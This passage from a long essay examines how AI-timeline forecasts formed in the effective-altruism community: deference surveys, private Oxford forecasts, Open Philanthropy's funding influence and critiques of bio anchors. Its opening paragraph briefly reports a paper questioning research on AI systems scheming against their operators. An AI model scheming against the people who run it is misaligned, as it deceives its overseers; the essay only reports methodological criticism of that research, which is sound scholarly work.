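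Transformer also quotes a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues about related research on whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them. They compare this research with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They write that most papers reporting scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expects AGI soon. They want stricter methods because they take the risk seriously. Forecasters have fewer ambiguous actions to interpret, but they decide which milestone counts and whether success on a test means that AI could do the job, and those who expect AGI soon may be generous in both judgments.

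### Whom do people rely on?

Sam Clarke tried to find out how many separate sources lay behind the opinions he kept hearing. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that community members were treating each other's dates as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident and could draw groups of friends toward the same date for no good reason. He suggested that people report where their number came from. For example, someone might say they had spent half an hour putting their own figures into bio anchors and got 2030, but hadn't checked the model's assumptions.

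A comment under the post describes what can happen when nobody does this. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later, so deference had led everyone to the correct answer. But a listener who counted these as separate predictions would have been far more confident than the evidence justified.

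*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports a survey that Clarke ran in October 2022. It was open to anyone who saw the announcement, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum responded. They ranked the three people they deferred to most and could include themselves.

The two most common answers were the respondents' own views and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano (the alignment researcher who founded Hilton's organization), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone further down, or more. Respondents therefore named Cotra roughly four times as often, or more, as anyone outside this leading group. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

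Clarke and McCaffary then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and bio anchors itself in one cluster, which they called Open Philanthropy for want of a better name. Yudkowsky went with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own. So three of the five most trusted people were in a single cluster. Even this grouping may overstate how independent the views are, because Kokotajlo later said that he got his own date by changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet.

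The survey probably understates deference. Respondents named only the people they deferred to directly, so someone who relied on Karnofsky was not counted as relying on Cotra, although Karnofsky had drawn on Cotra. One reader suspected that many of the people named less often also deferred to those named most often. Respondents may also have overstated their independence. The same reader said that in this community it is "cool to say you have inside views", and another suggested that the survey measured whom people claim to defer to.

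Some people may defer to others without noticing. A commenter on Clarke's original post points out that someone who hears technical reasons why AI is some number of years away may think they are responding to the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker also chooses which reasons to mention, so a listener who hears three arguments for 2035 and none against it can work through all three carefully and still be relying on the speaker's judgment.

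The survey's 91 respondents chose to take part and can't represent either forum, let alone the people who build timeline models. Their answers indicate whom an interested audience trusted in late 2022, just before ChatGPT, but not whether professional forecasters relied on Cotra as much. Epoch's staff apparently didn't, since a reader noted that they had given Cotra less weight than the respondents had, and Samotsvety and Metaculus more.

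People on these forums apparently gain status by saying they have reached their own view. This also counts against the harshest version of the echo chamber charge, because members of the cults with which Nguyen compares echo chambers gain nothing by saying they ignored the leader. The prospect of status can lead people to exaggerate their independence, but it also gives some of them a reason to work things out for themselves.

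Distrust of outsiders is harder to establish. One commenter on Clarke's post proposed the word "anti-deference" for rejecting a view because of who holds it, and named the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus as people whose views are treated this way. If Marcus says that deep learning can't produce AGI and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, the commenter wrote, people might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. This would be an echo chamber in Nguyen's full sense, because arguments against a belief would strengthen it. The commenter also listed fields that the community tends to overlook, including cognitive science and the history of technology, which sounds more like a bubble.

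The comment describes a danger but doesn't document any cases. People often give specific reasons for discounting outsiders. One reader of the survey was pleased that respondents rarely deferred to the large surveys of AI researchers, because many of those researchers had given inconsistent answers and because forecasting AGI isn't their job. An outsider can check the inconsistency and argue about whether it matters. The second reason is less specific, since it would apply to nearly everybody outside the network and to many people inside it.

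Members criticize each other's work in public. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* was written to criticize both the claims in Karnofsky's synthesis and his presentation of them. It was an entry in a challenge run by Training for Good, a group that trains effective altruists, which suggests that the community does not try to protect its leaders from rebuttal. But critics from the same forums may well share the assumptions that an outsider would question first.

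### What insiders believed before they compared notes

The best evidence about private opinions comes from an exercise at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 Toby Ord, who worked there, asked well-known members of staff to draw curves showing how likely AGI was to arrive by each year, without seeing each other's curves as they drew. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord described the exercise in December 2025 in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

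The eight dates span 55 years, so the group doesn't seem to hold a single view, but five of the dates fall between 2032 and 2035. If those five people knew as little about the date as most forecasters say they do, it would be surprising for them to land within three years of each other by chance. They may have responded to the same evidence, or they may have influenced each other in conversation. Drawing the curves separately prevented copying on the day, but it couldn't remove the influence of a year of earlier conversations.

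William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote in the same discussion that 2017 was the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare". A couple of leading safety researchers had started to argue that AGI might be only five years away, and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people. MacAskill said that his own timelines had been wrong then, and that nobody should assume he spoke for Oxford.

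Ord thinks the dates have held up well. That is reasonable for the cluster around 2034, though by most definitions the event hasn't happened yet. He reported the figures eight years later, and they don't include Nick Bostrom, the institute's director and its best-known writer on the subject. Still, he read them from the original curves, not from memory, and he included the two late dates, which make the forecasts look less prescient.

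The exercise also shows that the bio anchors forecast differed from what many people in the network already believed. Six of the eight Oxford medians were at least fifteen years earlier than the 2050 date Cotra published in 2020. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the date in her report, and he recalled that close advisers to the organization had timelines of ten to twenty years.

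Outsiders may have seen less disagreement than there was. Another participant in the same discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that people who learned their views would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, not that it was dangerous. This is a single anonymous recollection, and the writer wouldn't give details of the event.

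Private dissent is evidence against an echo chamber, but people who read only the published reports can't see it. In 2020, such a reader would have found one detailed model with a median around 2050 and no equally detailed case for 2034. Yudkowsky similarly says he can infer little from tolerance of dissent about whose views determined the grants.

Open disagreement is easier to find at Epoch AI, which published the weights its staff gave to each model. Epoch says some of its team trusted inside-view and outside-view models equally, while others preferred the inside view. One rater gave bio anchors a weight of 0.83 and the semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50.

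Applying each rater's weights to the five models gives an average chance of transformative AI by 2050 of about 41% for the first rater and about 26% for the second. Both raters worked at the same small organization, had the same main donor and read the same five models. Epoch warns that the weights may not match its staff's overall views, but they show how differently colleagues judged the same evidence.

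### The dates that members hold now

The dates still vary widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Ord, collects several forecasts and argues that readers shouldn't choose between them. The table adds METR's model and the date Matthew Barnett of Mechanize gave in December 2025.

| Forecaster | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2030 | AI matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
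| METR's eight-parameter model | Late 2032 | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development |
| Toby Ord | 2038 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress |
| Ege Erdil, Mechanize, formerly Epoch | 2045 | AI fully automates remote work |
| Matthew Barnett, Mechanize, formerly Epoch | About 2045 | Software makes the world economy grow ten times as fast |

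Epoch as an organization doesn't appear in the table because its recent work examines particular assumptions and trends instead of naming a date.

Part of the fifteen-year gap between Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett comes from their definitions. Barnett uses the stricter definition of "transformative" in Cotra's report, which requires that using the software wherever it was profitable would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, doubling it in about four years. He notes that most economists find even 6% a year implausible this century, and he thinks a median of around 2050 is still reasonable for an event this extreme. Both men could be right if AI matched the best experts in 2030 but took until 2045 to raise growth that much.

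It is fairer to compare forecasts that answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Ord notes that their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions had the same general shape and overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. This looks like a response to evidence, because two people who had merely joined opposite camps would have no reason to move toward each other, but it could also be the result of a long argument between people who respect each other.

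Each forecaster is also very unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from three to a hundred years away. In an August 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought a later date more likely.

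Kokotajlo's interval is wider than the gap between the earliest and latest medians in the table. When the members of a group are each very uncertain but disagree less than that uncertainty would suggest, their errors are probably correlated. The table is too small and its definitions too mixed to estimate the correlation properly. Correlated errors don't have to come from conformity, since nobody can get evidence from the future.

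Ord argues that because so many well-informed people disagree, it would be unreasonable for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. Under this advice, the number of people who agree with any one forecast is less important. He suggests that a reader could do a lot worse than mix the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. All three, however, have worked in the network or advised organizations in it. Disagreement within such a group shows that its members ought to be at least that uncertain, but not how much more uncertain they would be if the group had included the people who never joined.

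Ord does consider a wider range of views. He includes a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast has an 80% interval stretching from years to centuries, and he mentions company leaders and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel's case shows how easily one forecast can be mistaken for two. Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role. To illustrate his uncertainty, he used a curve drawn by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and said it was pretty much his own view.

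### Different assumptions, or different numbers?

Forecasters can disagree about the inputs to a model or about whether it is the right kind of model. If two people would reach the same date once they agreed on every number, their disagreement is about inputs. This was mostly true of Kokotajlo and Cotra in 2020, because they shared a framework. Better measurements could settle an argument like theirs, but would do much less to settle one between Cotra and someone who thinks the amount of compute is irrelevant.

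Members of the network have disagreed about what kind of evidence to use. Davidson's semi-informative priors and Erdil's phase transitions don't rely on an estimate of how much compute a brain-like system needs, and the Epoch rater who preferred Davidson's model to Cotra's was choosing a different kind of evidence. Most models published since 2025, though, extend trends in compute or in the length of tasks AI can complete, then add an estimate of how much AI will speed up its own development.

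That last step is where some of the sharpest internal criticism now falls. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers might not produce an explosion of progress, because somebody has to divide up their work, coordinate it and put the pieces back together. A simple formula from computer science shows why this could matter so much. If a share s of a project has to happen one step after another, then N equally fast researchers can finish it faster than one researcher by a factor of

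1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With s at 5%, a thousand researchers are about 19.6 times as fast as one, and a million are only about 20 times as fast. But s needn't stay fixed, and Trammell analyzes whether people can find better ways to divide the work. Still, a model that leaves out this limit won't show its effect, however carefully its users choose the other numbers.

Other work on Epoch's list raises similar doubts. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote in November 2025 that the debate over whether AI software could rapidly improve itself rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they called for experiments. In July 2026 Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham reported that leading AI models played the same board game thirty times without getting better, and scored far below expert humans. Patel's milestone requires the ability to learn from experience. If models lack that ability,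 the question is what kind of system developers have to invent, which can't be inferred from the growth rate of compute.

Defenders of the compute-based framework can reply that a modeler could add the technology of dividing up research, which Trammell's report itself calls a "missing parameter". Kokotajlo valued this flexibility in bio anchors, but it also hides how deep a disagreement goes. A reader who sees only two forecasters' dates can't tell that one entered a huge number because they think the whole approach will fail, while the other thinks it will succeed slowly.

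The disagreement has limits, since every median in the table falls within two decades of 2026. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, the phrase meant that AGI was at least thirty years away, if it came this century at all. Many people who defend long timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Hardly anyone with a date in these comparisons holds the view that the commenter on Clarke's post attributed to Marcus, that deep learning will never reach human-level AI.

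Erdil's own forecasts have moved across much of this range. In 2022 he rejected the dates in bio anchors as much too early, but his median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045. The two forecasts are about different events, but his outlook has clearly changed. He worked at Epoch for much of the time between them, and AI systems improved enormously in the same years, so either the evidence or his colleagues could have changed his mind.

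## Did the main funder shape the conclusions?

The accusations against Open Philanthropy concern ways that money can change a field's conclusions even when everyone in it is honest. They don't involve anyone telling a forecaster which date to publish.

### How funding can move a field without dishonesty

A funder naturally supports researchers whose methods make sense to its staff. If those methods tend to give early dates, early dates become more common in print without any researcher changing their mind.

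The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner examined this effect in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), using a class of heart drugs as their historical example. Many cardiologists judged these drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent sudden deaths. Drug companies funded researchers who used this measure, which let those researchers run more studies and gain more influence. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs more than doubled them.

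Holman and Bruner simulated a community of scientists who compare two treatments and share their results. The scientists use different methods, some of which make a company's product look better than it is. The company gives extra money to scientists who already use those methods, without bribing anyone, and newcomers tend to copy the most productive scientists. Together, the funding and the copying can lead the community to prefer the worse treatment.

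A simplified example shows how this might work with timelines. Ten forecasters each publish one report a year. Five use a method that gives dates around 2035, and five use one that gives dates around 2060. A funder finds the early method more sensible and pays the forecasters who use it enough to publish three reports a year each. Three-quarters of all reports now give dates around 2035. If half the forecasters then retire, and newcomers choose methods in proportion to the reports they read, 62.5% of forecasters will use the early method and they will publish 83% of the reports. After a second such turnover, the figures will be 73% and 89%. The late method would gain just as much if the funder preferred it instead.

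Holman and Bruner also warn that adding independent money can make matters worse, because a neutral agency that rewards productive researchers will reward those whom the company's funding made productive. New donors to AI forecasting could make the same mistake if they simply supported the best-known groups.

Funders also choose which questions get studied. A donor could pay for five studies of when there will be enough computing power for advanced AI, and none of whether computing power alone is enough to produce it. Even if all five were excellent, a reader would get a one-sided picture.

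Grantees may also guess what a funder wants to hear without noticing that they are doing it. A researcher with two reasonable ways to set an uncertain parameter may feel more comfortable with the one the funder's staff would choose. Silence from people who fear losing a grant is especially hard to detect, because the forecasts others publish can all be sincere.

### Drug companies and philanthropists

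Medicine has the best evidence that research findings correlate with sponsorship. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

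Most of the usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well on randomization and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias seems to come partly from choices those measures miss, such as what to compare a drug with and how to describe the outcome. A timeline report could likewise have careful calculations and still lean toward one answer because of its assumptions or its summary.

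No comparable test is possible for timeline forecasts. Lundh and colleagues could pool thousands of studies, and they knew which result each company wanted. Epoch AI's 2023 review covered only five models, and the two from Open Philanthropy disagreed sharply. Five models are too few to separate the effect of a funder from the effect of a method.

Arata Kochi's complaint about malaria research resembles the one about AI more closely, because it concerned a charity. Kochi ran the World Health Organization's malaria program. In a memo that the New York Times reported in February 2008, he told the organization's head that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a cartel" because their funding was linked and each had an interest in protecting the others' work. He said this made it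 hard to find independent reviewers.

Kochi objected in particular to pressure for a policy of giving babies an antimalarial drug during routine vaccination visits, because he thought the evidence was too weak. After further review, the World Health Organization recommended the treatment in 2010 for parts of Africa. Kochi could still have been right about the lack of independent reviewers, because relying on one main funder makes even a correct conclusion harder to check.

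A drug company earns money if a trial succeeds, but a philanthropic funder's interests are less obvious. Open Philanthropy didn't sell forecasts. It used them to plan its grants, so it had a reason to want accurate forecasts, because a badly wrong date could lead it to waste money.

The funder had other interests as well. A forecast date too far away makes the cause look less urgent, while one that is very close can make its supporters look foolish. Staff may want to earn academics' respect and to agree with their friends. They also give away someone else's fortune, so they have to keep their own donor satisfied.

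There were financial and family interests too. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, whose value rises when investors expect rapid progress. In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky writes that he could not claim impartiality while married to the president of an AI company, even if he gave up all the equity. These interests don't all favor the same date. A critic can say in advance which way a drug company's biased result should lean, but to do the same for Open Philanthropy, they would first have to argue about which audience it most wanted to please.

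### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest public argument that Open Philanthropy's beliefs had distorted the field. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the organization believed AGI was at least about thirty years away and put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or less. He said it had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, that they controlled its grants, and that it promoted them at the expense of better ones.

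Yudkowsky mainly cited bio anchors and a report in which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Neither was an official Open Philanthropy position, but Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organization's view, and that his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those beliefs.

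He invited people to prove him wrong by citing cases from before ChatGPT in which people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level staff.

The date matters because, as Yudkowsky explains in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, ChatGPT changed which opinions would earn a person contemptuous looks. He suspects that Open Philanthropy had settled on whatever beliefs best balanced the looks it got from the people it cared about. He accepts that its staff were earnest, but thinks they failed to form beliefs that "aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends" and didn't realize how difficult that was.

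When someone asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of sincere researchers, he pointed to selection and to researchers' implicit knowledge of who pays them. He had no estimate of how much each contributed. The same mechanisms operate in medicine, but he inferred them from how he thinks large organizations behave and didn't identify a grantee who had changed a forecast.

Yudkowsky had a stake in the question because he led an organization that wanted the money. One participant in the discussion had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility if it got too close to MIRI. The same participant said that, by Open Philanthropy's published account of an early grant to MIRI, it considered giving between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount partly because of the signal the amount would send. If so, outsiders'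 opinions affected at least one grant. That supports Yudkowsky's idea that reputation mattered, though it concerns MIRI's standing more than anyone's timeline.

A gift can also make someone more independent. Yudkowsky says he once received a personal gift of cryptocurrency, separate from MIRI's funds, partly to give him enough savings to feel free to speak his mind or change it. A grant that a person must renew every two years can't offer the same security.

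### Did long timelines control the grants?

Several people who knew Open Philanthropy replied. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted part of the charge. He wrote that if one had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy in 2020, a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But he thought these beliefs made little difference to its grants for technical research, and he didn't remember any effort to promote them.

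He also recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and being refused, because the staff member didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating and argued that his group was far too opinionated to simply adopt them, but he conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought many people did defer to Open Philanthropy, though more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money.

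This is direct evidence that at least one staff member saw the danger and tried to prevent it. It's hard to know how well such caution worked, because grantees could still learn what Open Philanthropy thought about timelines from the long reports its own researchers wrote and it published. The recollection conflicts with Yudkowsky's, in which staff told an applicant exactly which reports to keep in mind. Both could be accurate if different employees behaved differently, or if staff were more cautious with existing grantees than with applicants.

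Others argued that even if Open Philanthropy had long timelines, it often gave money as though AI would come sooner. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had the impression that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that his belief in at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to ranking AI so high, though AI would probably have remained one of the organization's priorities without that belief.

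A funder whose median forecast for transformative AI is thirty years away can still spend most of its money preparing for an arrival within twenty. Suppose the chance of arrival within twenty years is 10%. A grant that helps only in that case is the better choice if it would do more than nine times as much good then as an alternative grant would do if AI came later. That could happen if very few people were preparing for an early arrival and many would have time to prepare for a late one. With a 30% chance, the early grant would need to do only about 2.3 times as much good.

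Karnofsky made a similar defense. He thinks a person can make good decisions with mediocre predictions, and he compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock but not the full range of prices it might reach. From 2016 to 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action.

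He also doubted that following people with shorter timelines would have led to better grants. He recalled that many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and that some thought Open Philanthropy should spend as much as it could as fast as it could. He still considers that a mistake.

Karnofsky made some concessions about the forecast itself. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he thinks Kokotajlo was more correct than he was in an earlier exchange. But he knew of very few people who had contradicted him at the time with comparably specific forecasts that now look better. Karnofsky was defending his own record, so his account needs support from other evidence. The 2016 post provides some, because he wrote it long before anyone made this accusation.

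Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells passengers it has a 10% chance of going down within a week. The expert may sincerely want people to prepare, but he makes them less likely to run for the lifeboats. Yudkowsky also thought that a funder who expects AI to take decades, and pays researchers to write papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good.

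Yudkowsky's opponents addressed where the money went, but much of his complaint was about what other people inferred from the funding. He has a better case on that part. The participant who cited the 2016 post thought Open Philanthropy had encouraged people to plan for AI within thirty years, but acknowledged that this didn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about publicity. The former grantee didn't know whether Open Philanthropy would have funded campaigns to spread shorter timelines, and remembered few such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

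The published record is mixed. Cotra asked readers not to share her charts on social media, which suggests she wasn't trying to promote her forecast. Karnofsky, however, recommended bio anchors to a general audience. His median was later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that dissent among Open Philanthropy's leaders mostly favored longer timelines.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt offered a milder reading. He saw the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and lay out the reasoning for others to challenge. He agreed that it was "kinda" confounding that their authors worked for a big funder, but considered this minor compared with the benefit of having such detailed arguments. That is a fair defense of publishing the reports, but the problem remains that a funder's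 forecast implicitly signals what the funder finds reasonable.

### Was the shorter model held back?

Davidson published the takeoff model two months after ChatGPT appeared, and its median was ten years earlier than that of bio anchors. A cynic could suspect that Open Philanthropy had waited to publish until short timelines were respectable, or had changed its conclusions to fit the change in opinion.

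An engineer who helped build the model said in the discussion that its basic structure and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how robust the results were. Consistent with this account, Davidson's acknowledgments in the *Takeoff speeds report* thank more than two dozen people for feedback, including Kokotajlo, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky himself. A large organization could hardly have done all of that in two months.

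This is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't cause the shorter forecast. But the engineer said that the report was nearly final "well before ChatGPT was released", which doesn't explain why it came out afterward. The former grantee attributed the delay to the slow last stage of expert review and polishing that such reports went through. He had watched the research team at work and didn't believe it would have held a report back for appearances. Without internal records of the decision, his testimony is the best evidence about the delay.

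In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Cotra also moved to an earlier median. So two of Open Philanthropy's researchers reached shorter timelines when, according to Yudkowsky, holding such views still hurt people socially. Neither case meets his standard, because neither shows that those views determined grants at the time. But both are evidence against the idea that people at Open Philanthropy couldn't change their minds until everyone else had.

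Open Philanthropy's grantees didn't all share its published dates, either. It funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where most of the staff in Ord's 2017 exercise expected AGI well before the later bio anchors date. But Ord didn't publish their dates until 2025.

### What advisers would say only in confidence

At the private talk in 2018, advisers or close associates of Open Philanthropy reportedly discussed short timelines only in confidence, which raises the same problem more sharply. The person who described the talk thought such confidentiality was "a significant part of the dynamics" behind what Open Philanthropy believed and signaled.

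If that is right, the published forecasts are an unrepresentative sample of what informed people thought. Suppose six of ten advisers expect AGI within twenty years. If four of those six keep quiet and everyone else publishes, the public will see two early forecasts and four late ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that most advisers expect AGI to take more than twenty years. Collecting more published forecasts wouldn't correct this.

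The anonymous writer was describing an event from seven years earlier, and people may find it easier to remember private support for short timelines now that short timelines look more plausible. But the account agrees with MacAskill's impression of people around Open Philanthropy and with Ord's figures, which come from documents written at the time. Together, these sources make it fairly likely that timelines published before 2020 tended to be later than the ones people held privately, but they don't show how much later.

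Money may not have been why the advisers stayed quiet. They reportedly feared drawing others into building AI, so they might have said nothing even if Open Philanthropy had made no grants.

The recollection supports Yudkowsky's view that bio anchors gave the public a later date than it should have heard. But if the organization's own advisers privately expected AI much sooner, their views may have influenced grants that seemed to rest on the published date. He had asked his critics to demonstrate this kind of influence, and the secrecy makes it almost impossible to check.

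One participant wished that people would publish hashes of the beliefs they can't share. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. If the writer adds some random characters to the text, readers can't practically work it out from the code, but they can later confirm that the two match. An adviser could have published the hash of a dated forecast in 2018 and revealed the forecast in 2025, which would settle later arguments about who believed what. It wouldn't help anyone in 2018, and an adviser could cheat by publishing hashes of several forecasts and revealing only the best one.

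Payments can also be hidden by accident. During the discussion, one participant said he didn't think Open Philanthropy had paid for a set of AI forecasts organized by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised it, because he had found no matching grant. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts, probably by paying the forecasting company Hypermind directly. He thought the main effect of the funding was that he used Hypermind instead of a rival company. Anyone who relies on a grants database to identify independent forecasts could make the same mistake as the participant.

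### The opposite accusation

Most public critics of Open Philanthropy have worried that its money made advanced AI seem closer and more frightening than it is. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in Wired in 2022 that rich donors sympathetic to effective altruism had built up a field devoted to the supposed dangers of all-powerful AI, drawing attention and talent away from the harm AI systems already do. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund fellows working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics he interviewed thought this steered lawmakers toward worrying about speculative catastrophes and toward rules that could favor leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

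These critics mostly object to the choice of questions, and they don't trace any particular forecast date to a particular grant. Their concern is plausible. A funder that thinks advanced AI may be the most important issue of the century will pay for more work on it than a funder that doesn't, and officials will hear about it more often. The forecasts will therefore get more attention, regardless of whether their dates are early or late.

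Karnofsky's early sources give the critics some further support. In 2016 he relied on the views of three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and Amodei now runs it. Karnofsky warned at the time that the three weren't a representative sample of AI researchers. They were unusually optimistic about rapid progress, though they may also have been unusually well informed. Their views contributed a good deal to his belief in a real chance of AI within twenty years, and so to the priority Open Philanthropy gave to AI. In this case, researchers influenced the funder first.

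Open Philanthropy's two sets of critics judge it by different standards, so their opposite accusations don't show that it was about right. Yudkowsky compares its forecasts with what he thinks a sensible person would have believed, while Gebru and Bordelon's sources compare its priorities with those of other AI researchers and officials. The bio anchors median was about fifteen years later than the typical date among the Oxford staff in 2017, and about ten years earlier than the date that surveyed AI researchers gave in 2022. A funder could have made insiders' opinions look more cautious than they were and still given the public an earlier date than it would have heard elsewhere.

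Yudkowsky's theory about contemptuous looks would predict a date between those of two audiences. An honest researcher might also reach such a date after listening to both, so we can't tell from the date alone which happened.

The argument over superforecasters has the same weakness. If agreement and disagreement with the funder both count as evidence of influence, no forecast could be evidence against influence. Yudkowsky suggested that groups of superforecasters working for Open Philanthropy, whose forecasts of AI progress later proved much too low, could have sensed that it wanted them to disagree with it by predicting longer timelines. He said that its 2023 essay contest had rewarded the same kind of disagreement. Another participant replied that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should have moved toward its views, which were much less conservative than theirs. He added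 that one could just as easily invent a story in which Open Philanthropy wanted extreme opinions from others to make its own look moderate.

The strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy shaped the conclusions is that it hired the researchers who wrote the best-known models and decided which questions they would spend years on. This was an influence whatever answer it wanted. Without Open Philanthropy, bio anchors might not exist, and the field might have started from a different framework. The evidence that it pushed those researchers toward a particular answer is much weaker, since Cotra and Davidson disagreed with each other and both later moved to earlier dates. One report describes staff trying not to influence grantees, and another describes staff telling an applicant what to expect. There is no documented case of a forecaster changing a date to please the funder, but anyone who did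 would have had little reason to say so and might not have been aware of it.

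## What outside criticism did the models receive, and what did it change?

When critics called the debate insular in 2021, Karnofsky answered that outside experts had reviewed the main reports. The strength of that defense depends on who the reviewers were, who paid them, whether they examined the main assumptions, and what the authors changed in response.

### Reviews that Open Philanthropy arranged

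Open Philanthropy sent a draft of one of its long reports to experts before publishing it. It chose the reviewers itself, which probably mattered more than any fee, because a funder can pick lenient or harsh reviewers without telling them what to write.

Carlsmith's report on AI risk received tough reviews from a panel that included Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI. Carlsmith published the reviews, in which the panelists' estimates of the risk ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to well over 50%. He later raised his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but since he had critics on both sides, it is hard to attribute the change to any of them.

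Many of the reviewers had links to the funder, Open Philanthropy. Robin Hanson, the economist who reviewed Davidson's semi-informative priors, had received a grant from it in 2016 to study AI scenarios. Thorstad worked at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy supported. These links evidently didn't make the reviewers agree with the reports, but few people without one would have known the subject well enough to be asked.

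### Yudkowsky against bio anchors

The best-known criticism of bio anchors was a long, uncommissioned essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Yudkowsky published in December 2021. He rejected the first step of Cotra's argument, holding that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no evidence of the amount the other needs.

Yudkowsky applied the same argument to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The result depends on how the machine uses the power, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of arithmetic operations. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010.

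AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite lesson from this history. It notes that Moravec later changed his date to 2040, and that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar methods around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. It considers these forecasts surprisingly good compared with what most people expected at the time. But three forecasters are too few to show whether the method works or they were lucky.

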